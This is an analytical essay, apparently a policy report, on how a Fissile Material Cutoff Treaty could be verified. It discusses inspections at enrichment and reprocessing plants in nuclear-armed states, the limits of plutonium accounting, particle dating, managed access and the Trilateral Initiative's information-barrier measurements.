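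Christopher Ford, then the American special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, gave the fullest technical explanation. If inspectors found an undeclared container of plutonium in Japan or Brazil, the discovery would reveal a violation, because a non-weapon state must declare all such material. In Russia or the United States, the container might hold plutonium produced before the treaty took effect, which the treaty would not cover, or material meant for a permitted use. Inspectors would have to find out when and why the state had produced it.

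In *Five Plus Three*, a 2009 article published by the Arms Control Association, Ford pointed out that inspectors may struggle to date the original production of plutonium if a state has reprocessed it since first separating it. Inspectors may also learn little from dust samples taken at a weapons plant, because years of lawful production have already left particles everywhere.

This is a serious argument about old material and weapons sites, but much of the difficulty of proving purpose comes from the wording of the American draft. The International Panel on Fissile Materials would avoid this problem by requiring safeguards on all new production. Undeclared production would then break the treaty whatever its purpose, and inspectors would need to prove only that the material was new.

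Naval fuel remains a problem. A state could lawfully make HEU for submarines and withhold the fuel's design from inspectors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* conceded that it would be difficult to make sure none of this HEU went into weapons.

### The replies

The panel is convincing on cost. It estimated that inspections could cost less than the IAEA was already spending on safeguards. Even $100 million a year would equal about 0.004 cents per kilowatt-hour of the world's nuclear electricity, roughly a thousandth of what that electricity costs to generate.

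To protect sensitive information, the panel proposed managed access, meaning inspections under agreed limits. Meerburg and von Hippel report in *Complete Cutoff* that the US Department of Energy had told the managers of all its sites to plan for managed visits by the IAEA, but the Department of Defense demanded a blanket exemption for its own sites.

The panel claimed only that inspectors could verify a cutoff treaty as effectively as they verify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose safeguards in non-weapon states fall short of certainty. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Meerburg and von Hippel calculate that a measurement error of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also monitors the process and watches for suspicious activity, but some critics doubt that this is enough.

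If inspections had to give high confidence or be abandoned, safeguards in Japan would thus be at risk too. The Bush administration never proposed abandoning those. Rademaker called for vigorous efforts to get every country to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol in the same speech in which he rejected inspections for the cutoff treaty. Non-weapon states could fairly ask why imperfect inspections were worth having only in their own territory.

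Schaper (1999) argues in *Verification of a Fissile Material Cut-Off Treaty* that inspections need not be perfect, because their purpose is to deter cheating by making discovery likely enough. How likely discovery must be depends on how much the parties trust one another.

Ford advised every party to keep using its own intelligence whether or not international inspectors were at work. Inspections would give a government that followed this advice little reason for false confidence. Unlike the American draft, a treaty with inspections could also give that government locations and records to compare with its satellite pictures.

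Disarmament gave non-weapon states another reason to want inspections. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *A Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty and its Verification*, South Africa argued in 2002 for a verifiable treaty covering both past and future production, which would serve that goal. The panel argued that deep cuts in arsenals would require intrusive inspections in the weapon states anyway, and a cutoff treaty would let inspectors start learning how to do them.

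### The return to verification

President Obama reversed the policy soon after taking office. In Prague in April 2009, he called for a treaty that "verifiably ends" the production of fissile material for weapons. On 29 May, the Conference agreed on a programme of work that included negotiating such a treaty (Reif and Foley, 2009, *Factsheet on the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT)*). That July, Ford complained that the new administration had not explained why its predecessor's conclusions were wrong.

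By 2012, the United States again accepted international inspections, but only with a limited scope. That January, Rose Gottemoeller, a senior US State Department official, said that verification "should cover only new production", E-International Relations reports. In October, a department fact sheet said that the treaty would bring enrichment and reprocessing plants in nuclear-armed states under international monitoring.

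### How much cheating would matter?

Much of this dispute is about what "effective" verification means. Safeguards aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity by any state. The looser arms control test requires only detection in time to respond. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, traces the American version of this test to the 1980s. Paul Nitze, negotiating with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles, applied it to militarily significant violations. James Baker, as secretary of state, later added that verification should reveal patterns of smaller violations.

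Ford's official statement of 2007 kept the requirement of a timely response but left out military significance. If no violation is too small to matter, hardly any inspection system can meet the standard. In 2009, after leaving government, Ford again took the size of a violation into account, arguing that if China had 200 to 300 weapons, secretly making material for another 30 would not entirely upset the strategic balance, whereas enough HEU for a single Iranian bomb plainly would matter. Ford concluded that a treaty limited to the states with nuclear weapons might have "a fighting chance" of effective verification, at least while arsenals stayed near their current size. This is a large concession, since those are the states whose production the treaty is meant to stop.

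In the early 1960s, the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff* estimated that an inspection system for the Soviet Union would need about 450 technical staff and $10 million a year. The panel judged that, with good intelligence and access to suspect sites, the system could keep secret Soviet production below about 2 per cent of the Soviet stockpile a year, which it considered a fairly small military risk.

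Applying this figure to current estimates of weapon plutonium shows what a proportional standard would do, although nobody has proposed the figure as a rule for every state.

| State | Weapon plutonium, in significant quantities | 8 kg as a share of the stock | 2 per cent of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 11,000 | One part in 11,000 | 1,760 kg, or 220 significant quantities |
| Pakistan | About 60 | One part in 60 | About 10 kg, or just over one significant quantity |
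| A non-weapon state | None | A first bomb | Nothing |

Under such a rule, Russia could hide as much new plutonium in just over three months as Pakistan has in its entire weapon stock. Pakistan would gain almost nothing from the looser standard. Its allowance of 10 kg is about what one of its four production reactors might make in a year, so inspectors would have to notice if it secretly ran even one for weapons.

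Eight kilograms of fissile material is arguably less worrying in Russia, because it would give Russia no new military option. Ford also noted in 2009 that Russia and the United States were moving large quantities of material out of their weapon stocks, which suggested that neither had much reason to make more.

But a state's own stockpile is a poor measure of how much its cheating would matter to others. France announced in 2008 that it would reduce its arsenal to fewer than 300 warheads. Material for 220 more Russian bombs every year would matter to France even if it seemed trivial to the United States. The rule would also mean that the more plutonium a state had made before the treaty, the more it could secretly make afterwards. That advantage of a large arsenal gives a non-weapon state no reason to accept weaker inspections as fair.

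The arithmetic supports some flexibility in how inspectors work. In Russia or the United States, they might tolerate larger measurement errors than they do in Japan, or visit less often. But they would still have to visit to check that no large plant was being used for secret production. Producing 1,760 kg a year in secret would take more than a fifth of the capacity of a plant like Rokkasho.

A lower standard for nuclear-armed states could also spread to other states. Ford worried that a country such as Iran might join the cutoff treaty and then cite the treaty's weaker inspections as a reason to refuse the Additional Protocol. To prevent this, he proposed a separate treaty for eight states: the five weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan. The panel's requirement that non-weapon states adopt the Protocol addresses the same danger without excluding them from the treaty.

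## Can enrichment and reprocessing plants in weapon states be verified?

Even the narrowest treaty with inspections would send inspectors to enrichment and reprocessing plants. At enrichment plants, they would check whether the operator was making undeclared HEU, and at reprocessing plants, whether all the newly separated plutonium was where the operator said it was. The IAEA already does both jobs in non-weapon states, and it also inspects a few plants in weapon states. The methods work well at modern centrifuge plants that have never made HEU, but less well at Russia's old enrichment plants. At a large reprocessing plant, plutonium measurements aren't accurate enough to show on their own that one bomb's worth is missing.

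### Inside a centrifuge plant

Uranium passes through a centrifuge plant as uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed. It arrives in steel cylinders and flows through cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that do the enriching. It leaves in other cylinders, some holding enriched product and the rest depleted "tails".

The operator first gives the IAEA a description of the plant's design, and inspectors compare it with the building to learn where uranium can enter and leave. They return from time to time to check that the layout has not changed.

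Inspectors next check the plant's uranium accounts, which should balance because enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium. Suppose 100 kg of natural uranium goes in, containing 0.7 kg of uranium-235, and 10 kg of product comes out at 4.6 per cent. The product holds 0.46 kg of uranium-235, so the other 90 kg should hold 0.24 kg, or about 0.27 per cent. If it doesn't, the measurements or records are wrong, or some uranium has gone elsewhere. Inspectors check the whole inventory once a year. Traditionally they also visit every month to weigh and sample cylinders, which the operator has to keep on site until the inspectors arrive.

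The accounts cover only the cylinders that inspectors know about. So inspectors also make a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls to look for signs that the machines are enriching uranium further than the operator has declared.

Since 1995 inspectors have also taken swipe samples. Tiny amounts of gas leak from the equipment and settle as particles, which inspectors collect by wiping surfaces along an agreed route. A laboratory then measures their isotopes. In a plant that has only made reactor fuel, a particle of HEU is strong evidence of a violation, unless it came from another site. Podvig thinks sampling makes HEU production at such a plant virtually impossible to hide. But the results take several weeks, so samples alone can't reliably meet the IAEA's one-month target for HEU. Some Urenco plants also have instruments on the product pipes that show only whether enrichment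 has passed a set limit.

France's Georges Besse II, one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world, has gone further. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis of Operational Data* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that records the weight of every connected cylinder every ten minutes and stores the readings on a server in the inspectors' custody. Software then calculates whether the uranium entering the process matches the uranium leaving it. An undeclared feed cylinder would show up as an imbalance. The IAEA adopted the system in November 2020, dropped its monthly visits and cut its inspection days at the plant by 60 per cent. Euratom, which maintains the equipment, kept its own effort unchanged. Vial, Ganzorig and their colleagues work for the organisations that developed the system and wrote after only a few months of full use,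 so their assessment of its reliability is early and not independent.

Inspecting a centrifuge plant is cheap compared with building one. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that a large plant would need up to 150 inspection days a year, including 100 for monthly visits, which Georges Besse II no longer needs. It put the total cost at $0.3 million to $1.5 million a year, when one new American plant was expected to cost about $3.5 billion.

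### What the Hexapartite project settled

These methods grew out of a long argument over whether inspectors could enter the cascade halls. Owners of centrifuge technology did not want outsiders to see their machines. According to Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, disagreements about access and other basic issues had delayed a common approach for more than a decade when Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began the project in 1980. The IAEA and Euratom took part as observers, and the Soviet Union did not join.

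Walker's account, drawn from released government papers, shows that even close partners struggled to agree. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which owned Urenco, tried to form a joint position, but by late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA for the plant at Almelo.

Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years. Inspectors could enter the cascade halls without notice, but agreed rules governed how long the operator could delay them, how long they could stay and what they could do there. Outside the halls, they would rely on ordinary accounting, seals and cameras.

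The participants also shared an understanding that they would open all the centrifuge plants they built to inspection, including those in Britain and the United States. This is probably the best precedent for verifying a cutoff treaty at enrichment plants, because two weapon states accepted the same methods as their non-nuclear partners. However, the British and American offers are still voluntary, and the IAEA has seldom had the money to take them up.

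The approach also had a technical gap because it did not explicitly cover extra low-enriched uranium made from undeclared feed. It aimed to detect the removal of declared low-enriched uranium and the secret production of HEU. Some participants reportedly argued that the problem could not arise in non-weapon states because they had no undeclared uranium. That argument would not hold for Russia or China, where much of the uranium has never been under safeguards. The IAEA has since narrowed the gap with random short-notice inspections, flow monitors and an electronic "mailbox" in which operators deposit time-stamped records for inspectors to check later. Continuous weighing, as in France, narrows it further.

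### Russian centrifuges at Shaanxi

In 1993 China offered the IAEA access to a centrifuge plant in Shaanxi province that Russia had supplied. The Hexapartite methods did not fully suit it. The project's members had agreed to keep valves and flanges out of their cascade areas, which makes a plant easier to check. Russian-designed plants have more flexible piping, so a fixed instrument gives less assurance about how the whole plant is being operated. The site's remoteness also made unannounced visits hard to arrange.

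China, Russia and the IAEA set up the Tripartite Enrichment Project in the late 1990s to develop inspection methods for any plant with Russian centrifuges. By 2006, the IAEA had two monitors at China's Shaanxi plant that continuously measured the enrichment and quantity of the product. The partners have published little about how well the arrangement works, and Podvig found little information on how confident the IAEA is in its findings there. Shaanxi shows that China would admit inspectors to a Russian-built plant and that Russia would help design the inspections, but it provides much less evidence of how likely those inspections are to catch a violation.

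### Plants that once made HEU

Swipe samples are harder to interpret at a plant that once made HEU for weapons, because inspectors have to show whether a particle is old or new. This problem arises mainly in Russia, which converted its military enrichment plants to civilian use. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thought the large centrifuge hall at Novouralsk was probably in a building that produced HEU until the late 1980s.

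One remedy is for inspectors to collect old particles before the treaty takes effect and measure their uranium-234 and uranium-236. The proportions of these isotopes vary with the source of the uranium and the way the plant enriched it, so inspectors could compare later particles with this baseline and identify any that did not match. The panel cites a report that this method clearly identified old HEU particles at one safeguarded plant.

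Inspectors could also date the particles. Weapon-grade uranium contains about 1 per cent uranium-234, which decays into thorium-230. Freshly enriched uranium contains almost no thorium, so the amount present shows how long ago the plant made it. Only 0.03 per cent of the uranium-234 decays in a century, but the panel calculated that an HEU particle 3 micrometres wide, made in 1988, would contain about 376,000 atoms of thorium-230 by 2020, which the best laboratories could measure in 2008. A particle a third as wide would contain one twenty-seventh as many.

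The panel concluded that dating could work if the particle was fairly large and at least 20 to 30 years old. Recent particles are much harder to tell apart, because almost no thorium has had time to form. Old material from plants that stopped in the 1980s therefore becomes easier to recognise with each year of delay in negotiating the treaty.

That reasoning assumed that Russia had stopped making any HEU in 1988. Friess, Kütt and colleagues report in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that the plant at Zelenogorsk runs a cascade that makes HEU for fast reactors and research reactors. They also assume that Russia makes new HEU for naval reactors. A cutoff treaty would permit both uses, so a particle of newly made HEU found at such a plant might come from legal production. Podvig proposes confining permitted production to a few dedicated cascades, which would leave sampling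 useful at most other plants. Inspectors would have to watch the dedicated cascades much more closely.

Britain could face the same difficulty. IPFM reports that in June 2026 the British government asked Urenco to help re-establish a fuel cycle for defence reactors. If that led to HEU production at a site that now makes only civil fuel, HEU particles there would no longer be clear evidence of cheating.

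India and Pakistan may keep making HEU until the treaty takes effect, so dating the material would not help inspectors in those countries for many years. But their plants are tiny by commercial standards and may close under the treaty. The panel thought that if the plants stayed open, inspectors could do better with ordinary accounting than with swipe samples.

For the large converted plants, the panel proposed that inspectors at first look only for new HEU, then add full accounting of low-enriched uranium as soon as practical. It expected inspectors to detect new HEU within one to three months, which it considered adequate in states that already had large arsenals. It also advised these states to put any new capacity in separate, uncontaminated buildings, where the usual methods would work from the start.

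### Why reprocessing is harder to check

A reprocessing plant separates plutonium that can be used in a bomb, so finding such material there doesn't show a violation. Inspectors have to establish how much plutonium arrived, how much left and how much is still in the pipes.

Plutonium arrives at a reprocessing plant inside spent fuel, and reactor operators can only calculate how much there is, with errors of 3 to 10 per cent or more. Inspectors can first measure it well after the plant has dissolved the fuel and collected the solution in a calibrated tank, where they can measure the volume and plutonium concentration with an error of 0.3 to 1 per cent. They measure the plutonium again after separation, and also once a year, when the operator has cleaned out the plant and listed everything in it. The difference between the amount of plutonium that should be there and the amount they find is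 called "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal even when nobody has taken anything.

The Rokkasho plant is designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1 per cent of it plutonium. At that scale, a 1 per cent error in the yearly plutonium balance comes to ten significant quantities.

The error grows with throughput because measurement errors are usually a percentage of the amount measured rather than a fixed weight. Random errors partly cancel out over many batches, but a slightly miscalibrated tank skews every measurement in the same direction, so the total error grows in proportion to the plutonium. The table applies the same assumptions of 1 per cent plutonium and a 1 per cent error to plants of different sizes running at full capacity.

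| Plant | Spent fuel a year | Plutonium a year | 1 per cent error | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiuquan pilot plant, China | 50 tonnes | 500 kg | 5 kg | 0.6 |
| One Jinta plant, China | 200 tonnes | 2,000 kg | 20 kg | 2.5 |
| Rokkasho, Japan | 800 tonnes | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 10 |
| One La Hague plant, France | 1,000 tonnes | 10,000 kg | 100 kg | 12.5 |

At the pilot plant, accounting alone comes close to meeting the IAEA's standard. At Rokkasho, 8 kg is 0.1 per cent of the yearly output, and even laboratory analysis of finished plutonium powder has an error of about 0.2 per cent. Better instruments would help, but they are unlikely to solve the problem alone.

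The IAEA therefore monitors the process as well as the plutonium. At Rokkasho, it could check the design during construction and install its own instruments before concrete covered the pipes and radiation closed off parts of the plant. Cameras and radiation detectors follow the spent fuel until it dissolves, and other sensors track the solutions from tank to tank. There is also a laboratory on site, and inspectors are present continuously while the plant runs.

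This is the most thorough system anyone has designed for a large reprocessing plant, but it has not yet been tested over years of full production. Construction of the plant began in 1993, and after repeated delays the latest planned start is 2027, according to Friess and colleagues.

### Refitting the older plants

Inspectors can't repeat at an old plant what they did at Rokkasho, because many pipes are behind concrete or too radioactive to approach. Podvig judges that bringing most operating plants up to the same standard would be impossible. The question is how much assurance a cheaper system could give.

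The International Panel on Fissile Materials proposed replacing the permanent inspectors with eight random, short-notice visits a year, each by three inspectors for five days. Five inspectors would spend another ten days on the annual inventory. With 30 inspection days for other tasks, the total would be 200, compared with up to 1,000 for a large plant under existing safeguards. The operator would declare its plans and material flows in advance, and automatic instruments would record activity between visits.

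The panel estimated that the inspections would cost $400,000 a year, at $2,000 per inspection day. At the $8,000 a day that the Brookhaven study used, they would cost $1.6 million a year. Buying and installing the equipment would add about $20 million at the start. Because reprocessing accounted for most inspection days in every option that Brookhaven considered, a saving on this scale would greatly reduce the cost of verifying the whole treaty.

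According to the panel, the yearly uncertainty would be about 1 per cent, only slightly worse than at Rokkasho. The main drawback would be slower detection. Nine visits a year are nearly six weeks apart on average, so inspectors would often miss the IAEA's one-month target for separated plutonium. The panel accepted this in states that already have many weapons, but many non-weapon states would dispute that concession. No one has tested the full system at an old plant in a weapon state.

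The closest evidence comes from France, where Euratom inspects the two large reprocessing plants at La Hague, though neither was built under a cutoff treaty. IPFM counts 99 tonnes of French plutonium under Euratom safeguards. A weapon state can evidently run a large reprocessing industry with inspectors present, but this doesn't prove that the inspectors could detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium.

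Russia's RT-1 plant at Mayak would be more awkward to verify because it has reprocessed naval and other military fuel as well as civil fuel, and Russia may want to protect information about the military fuel. For plants built after the treaty takes effect, the panel saw no reason to apply lower standards than in Japan. Designers could build in the instruments from the start, which would also reduce the number of inspection days.

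### Closed plants and undeclared ones

Plants that are not operating are the easiest to monitor. The IAEA distinguishes a shutdown plant, which still contains nuclear material and could restart, from a closed-down plant, which the operator has emptied. A decommissioned plant no longer has the equipment needed to operate. At shutdown and closed-down plants, inspectors can seal equipment, install cameras and radiation monitors, and return occasionally to compare the plant with earlier photographs. They can also check satellite images for renewed activity. The panel thought these measures would be enough to show that a plant was not running, with a small fraction of the effort needed at a working plant.

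Some former military plants now do other work. Podvig suggests that governments declare every plant that has ever handled material covered by the treaty, and that inspectors then decide case by case how much monitoring each one needs.

Finding undeclared plants is much harder, especially when they contain centrifuges. Outsiders can remain unsure for a long time, as they did with North Korea. In 2008, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) described the existence of a North Korean enrichment programme as disputed. Two years later, North Korea itself revealed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Friess and colleagues believe that North Korea operates at least one more, and in June IPFM (2026) reported a new enrichment facility there.

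Large reprocessing plants are more visible. In *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, Zhang (2026) used satellite images of steam over the plant's boiler stacks, together with Chinese accounts, to conclude that the first plant at Jinta in Gansu province had started by mid-2025, although China had not announced it. Zhang could only place the start between late 2024 and mid-2025, and images of steam don't show how much plutonium a plant has separated.

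Satellite observation is similarly limited at China's two CFR-600 breeder reactors. Heat in the cooling water in October 2026 was consistent with the second reactor running, but both reactors discharge water at the same place, so the temperature could not show which one had warmed it. Remote observation is useful for deciding where to inspect, but inspectors still need to go inside a plant to find out what it is making.

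### Who inspects the plants now

The tables list the main plants in the nuclear-armed states. Capacities come mostly from Friess and colleagues, with later figures from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) for China and for Urenco's American plant. The inspection column relies partly on the IPFM's 2008 forecast for 2015, so the status of some American and Chinese plants may have changed. For Shaanxi and Lanzhou, the Parliament of Australia's *Enrichment plants* gives the same status as the IPFM. "Offered" means that a government has put the plant on its voluntary-offer list. Enrichment capacity is in separative work units (SWU), the industry's measure of enrichment effort.

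| State | Enrichment plant | Thousand SWU a year | International inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Georges Besse II | 7,500 | Euratom and IAEA |
| United Kingdom | Capenhurst (Urenco) | 4,500 | IAEA |
| United States | Eunice (Urenco) | About 4,800 | Offered to IAEA |
| United States | American Centrifuge Plant | 4.5 | Offered to IAEA |
| Russia | Novouralsk, Zelenogorsk, Angarsk and Seversk | 29,000 | None reported |
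| China | Hanzhong (Shaanxi), Russian-supplied units | 1,000 | IAEA |
| China | Hanzhong, Chinese-built units | About 1,600 | None reported |
| China | Lanzhou | About 4,400 | One unit of 500 offered to IAEA |
| China | Emeishan | About 4,000 | None reported |
| China | Three new plants at or near these sites, due to start from late 2026 | 4,500–6,000 | None reported |
| China | Heping (military and civil) | 230 | None reported |
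| India | Rattehalli | 17–31 | None |
| Pakistan | Kahuta, plus Gadwal (capacity unknown) | 30–45 | None |
| North Korea | Yongbyon, plus at least one other | 8–16 at Yongbyon | None |

| State | Reprocessing plant | Tonnes of spent fuel a year | International inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | La Hague, UP2 and UP3 | 2,000 | Euratom; offered to IAEA |
| Russia | Mayak RT-1 | 400 | None reported |
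| Russia | Zheleznogorsk | 220 | None reported |
| China | Jiuquan pilot plant | 50 | None reported |
| China | Jinta I | 200 | None reported |
| China | Jinta II (complete) and III (under construction) | 200 each | None reported |
| United States | H-Canyon, Savannah River | 15 | None reported |
| India | Tarapur (two plants), Kalpakkam and Trombay | 350 | None |
| Pakistan | Nilore, plus Chashma (starting up) | 70–140 | None |
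| Israel | Dimona | 40–100 | None |
| North Korea | Yongbyon | 100–150 | None |

Britain no longer appears in the second table because it shut its two large reprocessing plants in 2018 and 2022. For India, the table follows Friess and colleagues, who say the government has decided not to open any of its reprocessing plants to the IAEA. The Parliament of Australia's *Reprocessing plants*, which is older, lists Tarapur as safeguarded.

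On these figures, inspectors cover less than a quarter of the enrichment capacity now operating in the nuclear-armed states. Russia has about half of that capacity, in the type of plant where sampling results are hardest to interpret. The two French plants, which Euratom already covers, provide a little over half of the reprocessing capacity.

A formal right to inspect can fall out of use. A 1997 agreement lets the United States monitor about 15 tonnes of Russian weapon-grade plutonium. IPFM believes the agreement was still in force at the start of 2025 but doubts that Americans are carrying out inspections.

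### China's new plants and missing figures

China is expanding both enrichment and reprocessing faster than any other state in the tables. Zhang (2025) notes in *China's Uranium Enrichment* that the government publishes no figures on enrichment capacity, so outsiders estimate it from satellite images and assumptions about the centrifuges. IPFM estimates that the three new enrichment plants would raise capacity at the three main sites from about 11 million SWU a year to between 15.5 and 17 million.

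Civil demand could explain most of this. China plans to have 110 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2030, which would require 14.3 million SWU a year if each gigawatt needs about 0.13 million, as IPFM assumes. Some spare capacity is not unusual in a growing industry that may also export fuel. But the comparison shows only that the plants have a plausible civil purpose. The Russian-supplied units that the IAEA inspects at Hanzhong would provide only about 6 per cent of the planned enrichment capacity.

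Plutonium is more sensitive. China used to declare its civil stock to the IAEA each year, as several other states still do. Its last declaration listed 40.9 kg at the end of 2016, about five significant quantities. Zhang (2026) estimates that the pilot plant at Jiuquan has since separated around 500 kg a year, which would bring the stock to between 4 and 5 tonnes by 2026. That 1-tonne range equals 125 significant quantities, while China's entire military stock is only about 3 tonnes.

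The new plants could make the stock grow much faster. At full capacity, Jinta I would separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year, and Jinta II could double that. Zhang expected the second CFR-600 reactor to use about 1 tonne a year in domestic fuel. IPFM reported in November that this reactor had probably begun trial operation in the autumn and, according to an industry source, was using Russian HEU fuel. If so, China has even less immediate use for Jinta's plutonium, and most of it would go into storage.

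This plutonium is reactor-grade, and nobody has shown that China intends to put it in warheads. The concern is that it could. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, says China's small plutonium inventory would eventually limit its arsenal. Several tonnes of civil plutonium could raise that limit, and other governments can't judge by how much if they don't know the size of the stock.

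The missing figures would also be a problem under a cutoff treaty that covered only new production, because without a reliable opening figure, China could describe a newly found tonne of material as old stock. Declarations made now would give inspectors yearly totals to check against reactor records, plant records and the amount of spent fuel reprocessed.

Other states have been late too. By March 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had sent the IAEA its figures for the end of 2023, though Britain had published its own. China's gap in reporting is much longer and covers the years in which its industry grew most. Zhang argues that resuming the reports would be in China's interest. A government could report a false number, since the declarations involve no inspection. But China could resume them without waiting for the Conference, and it could invite the IAEA to examine Jinta III during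 construction, while the pipes are still accessible.

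## Can inspectors do their work without learning classified designs?

Inspections in nuclear-weapon states would bring foreigners into sites that governments have kept closed for decades. The Bush administration cited the risk to secrets as one reason to leave inspections out of the treaty. That risk depends on what inspectors could learn at each site.

### Four kinds of secret

Governments guard their warhead designs most closely. Knowing the mass, shape and isotopic composition of a plutonium component could help an enemy understand the owner's weapons or help another country build its own. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also limits what a weapon state may disclose, because it forbids helping any non-weapon state make nuclear weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA office for the project described in *The Trilateral Initiative*, reasons there that the same limit applies to what a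 weapon state may show an international agency.

| Secret | Whom a leak could harm | When inspectors would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Form and composition of weapon material | The owner, and everyone if it helped a new state build a bomb | If the treaty covered existing stocks, or during a challenge inspection at a weapons site |
| Traces of past military production | Mainly the owner | At former military plants |
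| Centrifuge designs | The owner's business, and everyone if it helped a new state enrich uranium | At every centrifuge plant |
| Naval reactor fuel | The owner's navy | When new HEU goes into submarine fuel |

Focused verification would have to deal with classified centrifuge designs, traces of past production and naval fuel. The Hexapartite rules on access to cascade halls already offer a way to protect centrifuge designs. Inspectors would need to measure warhead components routinely only if the treaty also covered existing stocks of fissile material.

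### An inspection at a former military plant

To illustrate managed access, suppose a weapon state stopped separating plutonium for weapons at a large site in the 1980s and now makes warhead parts in one of the old buildings. Another government suspects that the state has secretly resumed reprocessing there. The steps below combine the challenge procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which all five weapon states have joined, with detection methods that the International Panel on Fissile Materials proposed in 2008.

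The state has already declared its closed reprocessing plant and all its hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling very radioactive material by remote control. The challenge request names the suspect building and specifies a perimeter at least 10 metres outside its walls. On arrival, inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site to prevent anyone from removing evidence.

Inspectors can take air and soil samples outside the perimeter. Dissolving spent fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas, but an operator who knew that inspectors were coming could stop dissolving fuel. Other isotopes settle on the ground and stay there. The old military work at this site would also have left some of them, including iodine-129, which has a half-life of 17 million years. Ruthenium-106 would be more informative because its half-life is about a year. Almost none would remain from the 1980s, so finding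 it would point to recent work with spent fuel.

Before the inspectors enter the building, the host removes papers, switches off computers and puts covers over the warhead parts. If the inspectors want a photograph, the host takes it. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

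The inspectors can't take swipe samples inside, because the dust could reveal the composition of the weapon material. Instead, they look for features that a reprocessing plant needs. Its walls are typically 1 to 2 metres thick, and an ultrasonic gauge can measure them. Where the inspectors find a thick wall, they ask for a radiation reading on the other side. A simple Geiger counter is enough, and it can't identify traces of weapon plutonium because it measures only the strength of the radiation. The inspectors also look for a heavy crane, because making 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium means processing about 6 tonnes of irradiated uranium, which would arrive in casks weighing 10 tonnes or more.

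If the walls are thin, the radiation is low and there is no crane, the inspectors may conclude that nobody is reprocessing fuel in that building on any significant scale. They have not learned what the building is for, and their finding does not cover other sites. A thick wall with strong radiation behind it would not prove a violation. Hot cells at a South Korean institute that examines spent fuel, for example, have walls 0.8 to 1.2 metres thick. The inspectors would compare what they found with the state's declaration and ask to see more. If the host refused, they would have to report that the question was unresolved.

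Parts of this procedure have been used before. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention carry an instrument that could identify millions of chemicals, but its database is limited to about 3,000 related to chemical weapons, and they leave its hard drive behind. Between 2003 and 2006, Iran let the IAEA apply the Additional Protocol, which provides for managed access, and the agency used that access to uncover secret enrichment experiments at the Kalaye Electric Company, although Iran had no warheads to hide. The panel also suggested, for future development, a laser instrument that would show only whether uranium and fluorine were present together, a sign of leaked centrifuge gas.

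Inspectors would also need the legal right to do this work. The US Additional Protocol lets the US government refuse access to activities of direct national security significance if it decides that managed access would not protect them. Kile and Kelley (2012), in *Verifying a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*, argue that the IAEA would need a stronger mandate to collect data at former military plants, and more say over which experts and instruments it sends. They propose giving the job to a separate group within the agency. Kelley had led the IAEA's inspection team for Iraq.

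### The Trilateral Initiative

Warhead components pose a harder problem because the object that inspectors need to measure is secret. Russia, the United States and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996 to solve this problem. According to an IAEA press release (2001), the initiative was to develop a new verification system for weapon material that the two countries had released from their defence programmes.

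Ordinary safeguards did not suit this material because they rely on precise measurements, which would have revealed secrets. They also left the United States free to take back the 10 tonnes of HEU and 2 tonnes of plutonium it had offered for inspection in 1993, whereas material accepted under the Initiative was to stay under monitoring permanently.

The participants had to decide how much the IAEA should try to prove. The least ambitious option was to accept only material that its owner had already converted into unclassified forms, which would have needed no new system. The most ambitious was to follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The participants chose an option between these two, in which the IAEA would accept classified objects containing plutonium without trying to establish that they came from warheads. Identifying particular warhead parts would have required highly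 sensitive reference data.

They first looked for an instrument that would be incapable of picking up secrets, and found none that suited. So they decided to use precise instruments and hide the readings behind an "information barrier". A sealed container would go into a chamber with two kinds of detector. A computer would compare the readings with agreed limits, and the inspectors would see only lights marked pass or fail. The system would check whether

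- the container held plutonium,
- there was no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, which indicates weapon-grade material, and
- the plutonium weighed more than an agreed minimum.

Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit gamma rays of different energies, so the gamma-ray detector can measure the ratio of the two isotopes. Plutonium-240 also splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, and counting these gives its mass. Suppose the neutron counter finds 240 g of plutonium-240, and the gamma-ray detector finds 6 parts of it to 100 parts of plutonium-239. The container must then hold about 4 kg of plutonium-239, or 4.24 kg of the two isotopes together. If the agreed minimum is 3 kg, all the lights turn green. The inspector learns that the container holds more than 3 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, but not the exact mass or the isotope ratio.

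The owner would need to be sure that such a machine leaks no classified information, and the IAEA would need to be sure that nobody has rigged its green light. The more closely the owner guards the electronics, the harder it is for inspectors to check them. When the Initiative ended, its experts still wanted more work done on this problem.

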